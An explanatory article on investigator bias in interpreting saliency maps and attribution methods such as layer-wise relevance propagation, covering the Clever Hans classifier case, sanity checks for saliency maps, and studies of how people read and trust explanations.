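# Investigator bias in reading model explanations, and whether automated analysis reduces it

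## What is investigator bias in reading a model's explanations?

Investigator bias, in machine learning, is the influence of an examiner's expectations, knowledge and choices on what they conclude from explanations of a model's decisions. Researchers use these explanations because models are hard to inspect directly. An image classifier, for example, turns pixels into a label such as "horse" using a very large set of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing about why it produced that label by reading those numbers. For images, researchers therefore usually compute a saliency map, a picture that scores each part of the input by its importance to the model's output (a "heatmap" is a saliency map drawn in colour). The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. The person looking at the map then has to put into words what the scores mean.

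In a well-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older design built on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately. On a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where a line of text credited the photograph's source. The researchers concluded that this classifier was recognising horses by the source tag, and then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures and hardly any others.

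Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari switched the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". An intervention test like this changes the supposedly important feature and measures how the output changes. These results are the reason to believe that the classifier relied on the tag.

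Another interpretation in the same paper has less evidence behind it. A network that had learned to play the video game Breakout produced heatmaps with a lingering patch of high importance scores above the wall of bricks, where a ball earns points quickly. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the patch "clearly reveals the agent's strategy", and they credit the network with an appropriate "understanding" of the game. They had also watched it play, and what they saw fits this interpretation. But after losing a ball with its paddle off to one side, the same network could stall indefinitely until a random command restarted the game, which they take as a sign that it lacks deep understanding. The heatmap marked a region of the screen as important, and the researchers interpreted this as "strategy" and "understanding".

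### How layer-wise relevance propagation makes a map

All of these heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the result on (usually after replacing negative results with zero). LRP starts once the prediction is finished and runs the other way. It takes the output score, divides it among the neurons that fed the output, divides each of those shares among the neurons one layer further back, and stops at the pixels. The scores should then satisfy

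$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for input $x$ and $R_p$ is the relevance, or score, of pixel $p$. The basic rule for each backward step is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$, its activation times the connecting weight. In words, a neuron hands its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what each put in.

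Suppose a toy network has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. Hidden neuron A has weights 2 and 1, so it receives 2 from each input, and its value is 4. Hidden neuron B has weights 3 and −0.5, so it receives 3 from the first input and −1 from the second, and its value is 2. The output is their sum, 6. The backward step assigns 4 of the 6 to A and 2 to B. A's inputs contributed equally, so A passes 2 to each. B passes (3/2) × 2 = 3 to the first input and (−1/2) × 2 = −1 to the second. The first input ends with 2 + 3 = 5 and the second with 2 − 1 = 1, which sum to 6 as required. If the inputs were pixels, a heatmap would show the first as bright and the second as faint.

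Different rules for distributing relevance can produce different maps with the same sum, though. If only positive contributions count in the last step, B gives its whole 2 to the first pixel and the scores become 4 and 2. If each hidden neuron splits its relevance evenly regardless of contribution, they become 3 and 3. All three maps add up to 6 and describe the same network on the same input, yet the first pixel scores five times as high as the second in one map and the same in another. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the positive-only rule for their game-playing networks and the even split for the lowest stage of the Fisher vector classifier.

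Bach and colleagues themselves warned that a decomposition that satisfies the sum is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. They constructed one in which every input takes the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel could ever count as evidence against it. Some common rules do not preserve the sum. One adds a small number, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists it among the few LRP rules that let the total change from layer to layer. The Fisher vector heatmaps used that rule in their top layer, so the equation above holds only approximately for the horse picture.

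The same is true of other attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Each defines importance relative to choices the user rarely sees, such as which blank or average input the real one is compared with. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who ran six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. An attribution map therefore reflects the choice of rule as well as the model.

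### Local and global, faithful and plausible

An LRP map is a local explanation, which means it explains one decision on one input. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many inputs. Concept activation vectors, a technique of Kim and colleagues, are an example. The investigator collects pictures that share a property, such as stripes, and pictures that lack it, then fits a linear boundary between the model's internal representations of the two sets. The direction across that boundary represents stripes, and the investigator can measure how strongly the model's output changes along it. The result can cover a whole class of images, but it only describes how the model responds to stripes.

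Explanations of either sort can be good in two ways that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, which has to be tested on the model. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. The bright corner on the horse photograph was implausible but, as the cutting and pasting confirmed, faithful. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous, because a map that highlights the horse gives nobody a reason to check it. Such explanations can also be produced deliberately. Sarpong and Commey cite several demonstrations that an adversary can obtain almost any map they want while barely changing the model's predictions.

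### The claim of investigator bias

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) write in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that both local and global methods "suffer from a (human) investigator bias during analysis". (The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2019, and *Information Fusion* published it in 2022.) They argue that global methods measure only the effect of features somebody already knew about or expected, so these methods are poor at finding unexpected behaviour. Local methods give much more detail per image, but someone has to combine that detail across thousands or even millions of maps to understand the model. That work is tiring, and its success depends on the examiner's "keen perception and domain knowledge".

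Anders and colleagues make the claim briefly in a review of related work, to motivate automating the search, and cite no experiment on human readers there. Fraunhofer HHI, where several of them work, repeats the claim on its website, but that is not independent support. The part about global methods is also too broad. Anders and colleagues' own review includes techniques that synthesise the image a given neuron responds to most strongly, which don't require anyone to name a feature in advance. Someone must still interpret the image, so the examiner's expectations enter at that later step.

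The claim about local methods combines two separate problems. An investigator may tire partway through a million maps, and may also misjudge an individual map.

The coverage problem is the part of investigator bias that comes from examining only some explanations, or only anticipated features. If a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag, an examiner who draws ten horse maps at random has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of seeing no tagged picture. If a cue appears in only one picture in a hundred, an examiner who draws a hundred maps at random has a 37% chance of missing it, and needs about 300 maps to bring that chance below 5%. At 300 maps per class, the thousand classes of the ImageNet benchmark would require 300,000 maps. These figures assume that maps are chosen at random, which people seldom do.

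The projection problem is the part of investigator bias that comes from examiners reading their expectations into the explanations they examine. Suppose a heatmap is bright around a horse's head and the examiner writes down that the model recognises horses by their heads. The map only scores locations, so the same area would be bright if the classifier were responding to the bridle, the texture of the mane, or a dark outline against a pale sky. The examiner thinks of the head because that is how people recognise horses. Looking at another 300 maps will not help if the horses in them all wear bridles, and it may make matters worse, since each map looks like further confirmation. Painting out the bridle and rerunning the model would help show whether the classifier relies on it.

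So a method that helps with one problem may not help with the other. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups large numbers of saliency maps by similarity, can show an examiner tagged pictures they would otherwise never have seen, but a person still has to work out what the pictures in a group have in common.

Investigator bias lies in the person examining the model, and it can lead them to miss a real fault or find one that doesn't exist. It differs from bias in the data or in the model, though the literature uses the same word for all three. The source tags were an artifact, an accidental feature of the dataset, and the classifier's reliance on them was a fault in the classifier. Both were there whether or not anyone computed a heatmap.

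Describing what a model does and judging it are hard to separate when deciding whether a feature is an artifact or a legitimate cue. Anders and colleagues concede that this decision often depends on expert knowledge and on how one expects the model to behave. For example, the Fisher vector classifier recognised ships largely by the water in the lower half of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues count this as a shortcoming, and removing the background did hurt the classifier. But ships are found on water, and someone sorting holiday photographs might be content with the cue. A heatmap can't show whether the cue is acceptable. Expectations therefore have a proper role in judging what a model does, but they become a problem when they shape the description of it.

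### Clever Hans

The titles of both papers refer to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, a Mr von Osten, spent four years teaching him arithmetic, reading and music. Hans answered mostly by tapping a hoof, and he answered some strangers correctly even when von Osten was away. In September 1904, a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the zoological garden, examined him and reported that they found no trick. They also ruled out unintentional signals "of the kind which are at present familiar". Much of the public took this to mean that the horse could think.

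The psychologist Carl Stumpf, a member of the group, later admitted that he had expected the signals to be some sort of nasal whisper, not movements. He could not believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager had missed. The group had ruled out only the signals it knew how to recognise, which is the second form of the coverage problem.

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive experiments that autumn. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how he alternated questions to which the questioner knew the answer with questions to which nobody present knew it, a method experimenters would now call blinding. The alternation mattered because a tired or distracted horse would do badly on both kinds. When Hans had to tap out the number shown on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 if not. For addition, von Osten whispered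 one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

Tests with large blinders then showed that the help was visual. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found the signal. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly, and the horse began to tap. At the expected tap, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and the horse stopped. Pfungst discovered that he had been giving the signal too. In the laboratory he played the horse for 25 questioners, and all but two made the same movements, which were rarely as large as a millimetre.

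Machine-learning researchers named the Clever Hans strategy after the horse's behavior. A model using this strategy gets right answers from a cue that merely happens to accompany them in the data. The classifier relied on the source tag in the same way that Hans relied on the jerk of the questioner's head.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear the faint sound of a question spoken inwardly, and he tested this theory. When he blocked the supposed sound, by closing his nose and mouth or fitting the horse with ear-muffs, 19 out of 20 answers were wrong. When he left the sound a path, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated both series and got correct answers with the sound blocked. He did equally well when he didn't ask the question even inwardly. He ascribed von Osten's figures to autosuggestion. Those figures show about as sharp a contrast as Pfungst's own experiments, even though the theory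 was false, because von Osten believed the theory and was unknowingly giving the horse the cue.

*Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* treats the horse Clever Hans as the classic example of the experimenter expectancy effect, in which an observer's expectations change the subject's behaviour. An investigator's expectations don't change a finished saliency map, but they can still affect which maps the investigator chooses and how they interpret them. Both are forms of confirmation bias.

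*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, following the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, defines confirmation bias as the tendency to search for, interpret, favour and recall information in ways that support what one already believes. The standard example of biased searching is Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, recounted in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any increasing sequence. Most students guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and proposed only triples that fitted it. At the first attempt, 23 of the 29 got the rule wrong. Stumpf similarly complained that von Osten never thought to ask his horse Hans for the cube root of 729.

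The interpreting part corresponds to the projection problem. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* reports that once clinicians have a diagnosis in mind, they take ambiguous evidence as support for it and hold contrary evidence to a stricter standard. *Motivated explanation* describes the same bias even towards ideas that people are merely considering. An examiner who has just wondered whether a model uses the horse's head may already be inclined to read the next map as evidence that it does.

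Investigator bias includes more than confirmation bias. An investigator with no hypothesis can still stop after fifty maps out of boredom, or overlook a bright corner because they don't know that photographs carry source tags.

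## Do people see what they expect in saliency maps?

Researchers who publish saliency maps usually write down what they think the maps mean, so their papers record how experts interpret the maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined these interpretations for game-playing agents, neural networks that learn to play video games by trial and error. They started with 90 papers connected to four common ways of making saliency maps for such agents, and found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. They extracted 46 claims from this work, which dated from 2015 to 2019.

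All 46 claims treated the bright areas as where the agent was focusing. Forty also explained what the agent was doing or had learned. Only three came with any additional evidence.

Some of these explanations are hard to test. In the racing game Enduro, the bright area on one agent's map moved from the other cars to the mileage board when the agent had 13 cars left to overtake. The researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". In Seaquest, a submarine game, an agent shot at a diver who was bright on the map, and another team wrote that the agent had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it's unclear what observation could prove this explanation wrong. An agent that can't tell divers from enemies and an agent that shoots at anything moving could produce the same map and shot.

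According to Atrey and colleagues, people learn a video game by sorting what they see into objects, such as balls and paddles, and working out how those objects affect each other. Researchers then assume that bright patches in a saliency map correspond to the same objects and that patterns among the patches correspond to plans such as aiming. Atrey and colleagues conclude that these expectations "impose a strong bias" on researchers' interpretations.

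But this conclusion comes from reading papers, and Atrey and colleagues did not measure anyone's expectations. An untested claim may also be true. In all three cases with further evidence, that evidence supported the researchers' interpretation. One team suspected from its maps that a Ms Pacman agent had memorised its route, so it placed an extra pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it. Three published successes are too few to estimate how often such interpretations are right, especially since researchers may leave out failures. The survey is good evidence that researchers in this field often did not test their interpretations, but it can't show how many of the other 43 claims were mistaken.

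### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues then tested three interpretations themselves. The first was about Breakout, the game in which Lapuschkin and colleagues had seen a "strategy" in a patch of high scores above the bricks. Atrey and colleagues trained a different network, and its map was bright around a tunnel through the wall of bricks. People often interpret such maps as showing that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

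They first rewrote the interpretation as a claim that a test could prove wrong. It had to name the bright objects, what the agent had supposedly learned to recognise, and the resulting behaviour. In this case, the claim was that the bricks are bright because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. If that is right, the agent should respond to a tunnel wherever it is, so the bright patch should move with the tunnel.

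Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, tunnel included, using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can change the game state directly. The brightness around the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, the agent might have been responding to tunnels near the paddle. They therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, but the original brightness pattern did not reappear around the tunnel. Mirror images of the scene gave the same result. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on where things were on the screen, and that a tunnel alone did not explain it.

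This is decent evidence against the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one, such as that the agent aims at tunnels on the right. People see tunnels on the left and right as the same kind of thing, but a network trained mostly on one may not treat them alike. Describing the original map in terms of "tunnels" therefore added an assumption that the map did not contain, which is what the projection problem would look like in practice.

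However, Atrey and colleagues measured how bright the tunnel was in the saliency maps after they moved it, not how often the agent hit the ball towards it. If the maps were unfaithful, the agent could still be aiming at tunnels. They also studied only one agent, whose design they describe as an arbitrary choice.

### Patterns the researchers saw for themselves

The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. While watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies near the player tended to be brighter than distant ones, which makes intuitive sense because a nearby enemy is dangerous. They recorded the distance and brightness of five enemies over 1,000 frames and found correlations between −0.30 and 0.12. (A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear decrease in brightness with distance, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) When they moved the enemies closer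 or further away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04. They concluded that human observers are prone to seeing relationships that aren't there.

This conclusion looks slightly too strong given the results in the paper's appendix. The correlations above come from maps made by masking whole objects. Atrey and colleagues also made maps by blurring small regions and measuring how the agent's output changed. In those maps, all five enemies tended to be brighter when they were nearer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. Even the strongest of these accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in brightness, and moving the enemies had little consistent effect. So the researchers may have noticed a real but weak pattern and given it a causal explanation that failed.

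Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that readers project their expectations onto saliency maps. Experts stated what they saw in the maps, and measurements mostly did not confirm it. But the experts were one small team, and nobody with different expectations viewed the same maps for comparison.

The last test concerned the on-screen score, which was often as bright on the maps as the player. This could mean that the agent had learned to use the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, and the erratic scores clearly harmed its play. Yet the brightness of the score changed little from its original pattern over time. On the object-masking maps, the correlations between changes in brightness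 and changes in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered to the agent, but a reader could not have learned from them how the agent used the score or which changes would harm its play.

### Convincing maps of networks with random weights

Atrey and colleagues mostly questioned what people infer from a map. Some maps carry very little information about the model, and people may find them convincing anyway. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with two tests that have become standard.

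The first test compared a trained network's saliency map with maps made after replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers. The weights were replaced in stages, from the layer nearest the output back towards the image, until the network had lost everything it learned in training. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal.

The second test used a new network trained on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". The network memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Its saliency maps should therefore also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

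The simplest method they tested is the gradient. It scores each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $S$ is the network's score for a class and $x$ is the image. The gradient passed both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, its map looked almost the same when every weight in the network was random.

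Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. The detector's output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps and could even highlight what seemed to be the relevant parts of the object. They warn that a person who takes those edges for an explanation "is at risk of confirmation bias". For example, a reader who expects a network to recognise birds by their beaks will find a beak in the outline because the photograph contains one.

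Other methods had mixed results. One common method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. A related one, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one before multiplying. Randomizing the weights changed the scores for both methods, but a person looking at the map could still make out the bird.

For example, suppose an image has two black pixels and two white ones, with values (0, 0, 1, 1), and a trained network has the gradient (3, −2, 4, 1). Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives (0, 0, 4, 1). If the network is given random weights and its gradient becomes (−1, 5, 2, −3), multiplying gives (0, 0, 2, −3). The two gradients differ at every pixel, but both maps are blank where the image is black. If the heatmap shows only the size of each score and not its sign, both maps also light up where the image is white. On a picture of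 a white digit against a black background, the reader will see the digit whether the network is trained or random.

This also matters for layer-wise relevance propagation, because its basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in simple networks without added constants. In the toy network worked through earlier, the output changes by 5 for each unit of the first input and by 0.5 for each unit of the second. Multiplying these gradients by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives 5 and 1, the same scores as before.

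Adebayo and colleagues compared images and numbers, and did not ask any readers to interpret the maps. Their results establish that some maps are poor and that looking at them is a bad way to find this out, but they don't measure how often people are fooled. They do make the projection problem easier to isolate. If a map would be the same for a network with random weights, and someone looks at it and confidently describes what the network has learned, most of that description must have come from the reader.

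### The dispute over the randomisation test

The first of the two tests became a popular way to accept or reject attribution methods, but several researchers have since argued that it can give the wrong result.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected that the test images were affecting the results. A handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset is the only thing in its image, so a map of a trained network should highlight it. A network with random weights may also respond to the digit, since there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps will then look alike even if the method that made them is good.

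They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image contained two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of objects, which included espresso, and never from the other, which included baboons. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed it on this task. It highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a network with random weights.

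Yona and Greenfeld support this mainly with example maps, which readers have to compare by eye. They also conclude, pessimistically, that the test may be too weak to choose between the two methods if both pass once the task is fair. Maps are also hard to interpret because guided backpropagation can produce an attractive picture whether or not the map depends much on what the network has learned.

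Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. The first concerns how the test measures similarity. Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random static each time would therefore get an excellent result. Maps made from raw gradients are noisy, so part of their success in the test may come from the noise.

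The second objection is that replacing the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use information about it, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful map should be dark on the lake in both cases, but the test will score it lower for this. Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by covering parts of the image with a blurred copy and checking whether the output changed most where the map was brightest. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this test than the gradient. Binder helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation and so has some stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise is mathematical and anyone can check it.

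Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the static. The other randomises the whole network at once and calculates

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\xi(e)$ is the entropy, or disorder, of the scores in the original map and $\xi(\hat{e})$ is the entropy after randomisation. A positive result means that the map became more disordered, as it should. Averaging narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. So this kind of noise did distort the comparison, but roughly nine-tenths of the gap remained after averaging.

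Researchers still use the original test, with reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) gives an example in which the result depends on how similarity is measured. Randomizing the weights in the last three layers of a network left one method's maps almost identical to the originals on two similarity measures (about 0.99 and 1.00), but the maps scored only 0.45 to 0.56 on SSIM. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the test but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the test as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey add that a method can pass both original tests and still be useless for a given purpose.

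The two sides disagree about which methods are faithful, but they agree that a map should depend on the model it is meant to explain, and that visual inspection isn't enough to decide whether it does. Yet people normally use these maps by inspecting them. Yona and Greenfeld themselves introduce attribution as useful because an expert can check how far the scores "align with their own priors". That check can expose a badly behaved model, but it tests the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

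### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Investigators often have more than one explanation of the same decision and must choose which to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

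Their work mostly involved tables of data rather than images, so an explanation might be a list of facts about a loan applicant, each with a score. The data scientists typically looked at the five or ten features with the largest scores. They counted it as a disagreement if two methods listed different top features, put them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the decision. Krishna and colleagues turned each of these complaints into a formula. The simplest is feature agreement,

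$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the top $k$ features according to each method. If two methods each list five features and have three in common, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter version counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

One data scientist described a loan application that the model had rejected. One explanation method showed the applicant's bankruptcy counting towards the rejection, and another showed it counting against. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted given the first explanation but not the second. Their trust in the model therefore depended on which method they believed, and it would be easy to believe the one whose explanation made sense.

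In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on and why. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

This is not direct evidence of projection, because someone who always uses the same favourite method will sometimes get an answer they don't like, and someone who doesn't know how to decide may well tell their employer so. But a data scientist without a good rule can choose the explanation that fits what they already believed. That choice comes before they interpret any individual scores, and it can bias the conclusion even if every later step is careful.

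### Testing readers against a known answer

Testing whether people misread saliency maps requires a network whose real strategy is known. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built several such networks in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. For one network, the caption always matched the picture, so the network could learn from either. For the others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have been relying mainly on the picture.

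Fifty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers for small tasks. Each worker saw maps from one of two networks, either the one with no random captions or the one with only random captions. The worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two attribution methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image). In each task, workers saw four pictures with their saliency maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on 10-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

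Workers using the maps answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the 300 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so there is no sign that the maps helped. Workers were also very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For pictures of cabs, the network with matching captions relied mainly on the picture, but workers thought it relied more on the caption.

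The design can't separate workers projecting their expectations onto the maps from the maps being poor, because Kim and colleagues did not ask the workers what they expected before showing them the maps. Printed letters have sharp edges, and both attribution methods may have made the caption bright for that reason. In that case, a worker who chose the caption was correctly reading a misleading map. This explanation is supported by the fact that whenever one attribution method led workers to the right answer, the other did not. If the workers had been relying only on their expectations about cabs and captions, the method should have made little difference.

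The confidence ratings do point to a problem with the readers, since a careful reader of an ambiguous map should be unsure. But overconfidence is not the same as projection. The workers were also not experts, and the experiment appears in a paper that introduces a competing method, concept activation vectors, which identified the networks' strategies more accurately. (Kim and colleagues combined that method with a statistical test.)

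The experiment also made the workers' job easier than a real investigator's. The questionnaire named the two possible cues, and the workers only had to choose between them, whereas a real investigator would have to think of the source tag in the corner unprompted. The result is therefore little evidence about the coverage problem, except that it shows people can fail to identify the right feature even when it is visible and the questionnaire names it.

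### Explanation confirmation bias

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied a task in which readers could form their own view. They used a well-known set of questions whose answers appear in short passages of text. An AI system answered each question, and a saliency map highlighted the words that had supposedly led to its answer. Half of the AI's answers were wrong by design.

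Pafla and colleagues first had 40 people produce 156 explanations, some by highlighting words and some in writing. The researchers then gave 136 other participants human explanations, machine explanations or no explanation. The machine explanations included saliency maps from integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, as well as text written by ChatGPT.

Pafla and colleagues found that participants considered human-made maps more helpful than machine-made ones, and that the two kinds overlapped little. But there was no significant difference in the groups' performance. Across all groups, participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations did worse. The group with integrated gradients maps rated its explanations lowest but scored highest. Two groups without explanations also scored higher than the groups with human maps, ChatGPT's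 text or relevance propagation, though these differences could be due to chance.

Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge a map by comparing it with their own idea of which words matter. If the map matches, they accept it and become more willing to accept the AI's answer. Pafla and colleagues call this danger explanation confirmation bias. For example, suppose an AI is asked when a bridge opened, and the passage gives both the date work began and the date the bridge opened. A map that highlights the sentence about the bridge will look sensible to most readers, even if the AI has given the wrong date.

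This account is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the results. The experiment did not vary how well a map matched each participant's expectations, and the link between trust and poor performance is a correlation. Part of that link also follows from the design, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and anyone who trusted it throughout was bound to make many mistakes. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the trusting participants might have done best.

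The study mainly provides evidence about over-trust. A person may describe a map accurately and still be wrong to rely on the answer it accompanies. Over-trust and projection are easily confused because a plausible map encourages both, but they need different remedies. Warning people that the AI is often wrong might reduce over-trust, but it would not help them work out whether a bright patch on a horse means the head or the bridle.

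Other studies that Pafla and colleagues review have the same limitation, because they test whether explanations help people make decisions. A null result could mean that readers saw what they expected in the maps, that the maps were poor, or that readers understood the maps but had no use for them. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's predictions, whether or not the explanations are correct. A review of earlier experiments found only nine suitable studies among hundreds of papers, and no significant improvement in classification when people got explanations as well as the AI's prediction. But Morrison and colleagues found that causal explanations written by people can reduce over-reliance on an AI and improve decisions. They also found that people consider human explanations less helpful when the AI's prediction is wrong, which suggests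 that people don't accept every explanation blindly.

### Varying what readers expect

The direct way to test for projection is to vary what readers expect while showing them the same map. An experimenter could show one horse heatmap to two groups, telling the first that the classifier had a history of relying on printed text and the second that it had passed an inspection. If the groups then gave different accounts of what the classifier used, the map could not have caused the difference. None of the experiments above did this, and such studies appear to be rare, including in 2025 and 2026, although the diagnostic vignette experiments mentioned earlier use a similar approach with clinicians.

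A good version of this experiment could use existing methods. Kim and colleagues showed how to train networks whose real cue is known, which would let the experimenter count readers' errors as well as compare the groups. Maps of networks with random weights would be a useful control, because those networks have learned no strategy for a reader to find. Pfungst's experiments with the horse included a similar control, questions to which nobody present knew the answer.

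## Do different readers agree on what a saliency map shows?

Readers often disagree about what a saliency map shows, although this depends heavily on what researchers ask them. Inter-rater agreement, the degree to which independent readers give the same judgement of the same item, is easy to measure because researchers need only some maps and several readers, and don't have to know what the network relies on. But it is only indirect evidence about the projection problem. Readers with different expectations should describe the same map differently, but they will also differ if the map is vague or if they use words differently. Agreement is also limited as evidence, because readers who share an expectation may agree perfectly and still be wrong.

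### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two readers give the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two readers each look at saliency maps of 100 scans and say whether the bright area is on the lesion. Each says yes to 90 maps, and they give the same answer on 84. If both had picked their 90 maps at random, they would still agree on about 82, with both saying yes to about 81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and both saying no to about one (0.1 × 0.1 × 100).

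Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The low value reflects real disagreement about which maps missed the lesion. The totals imply that both readers said yes to 82 maps and both said no to two. Each reader thought that ten maps missed the lesion, so anyone using these readers to find the faulty maps would get two lists of ten with only two maps in common.

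Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each reader had said yes to 50 maps and they still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.68. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the answers were similarly distributed. Researchers often call values up to 0.20 "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels are only conventions.

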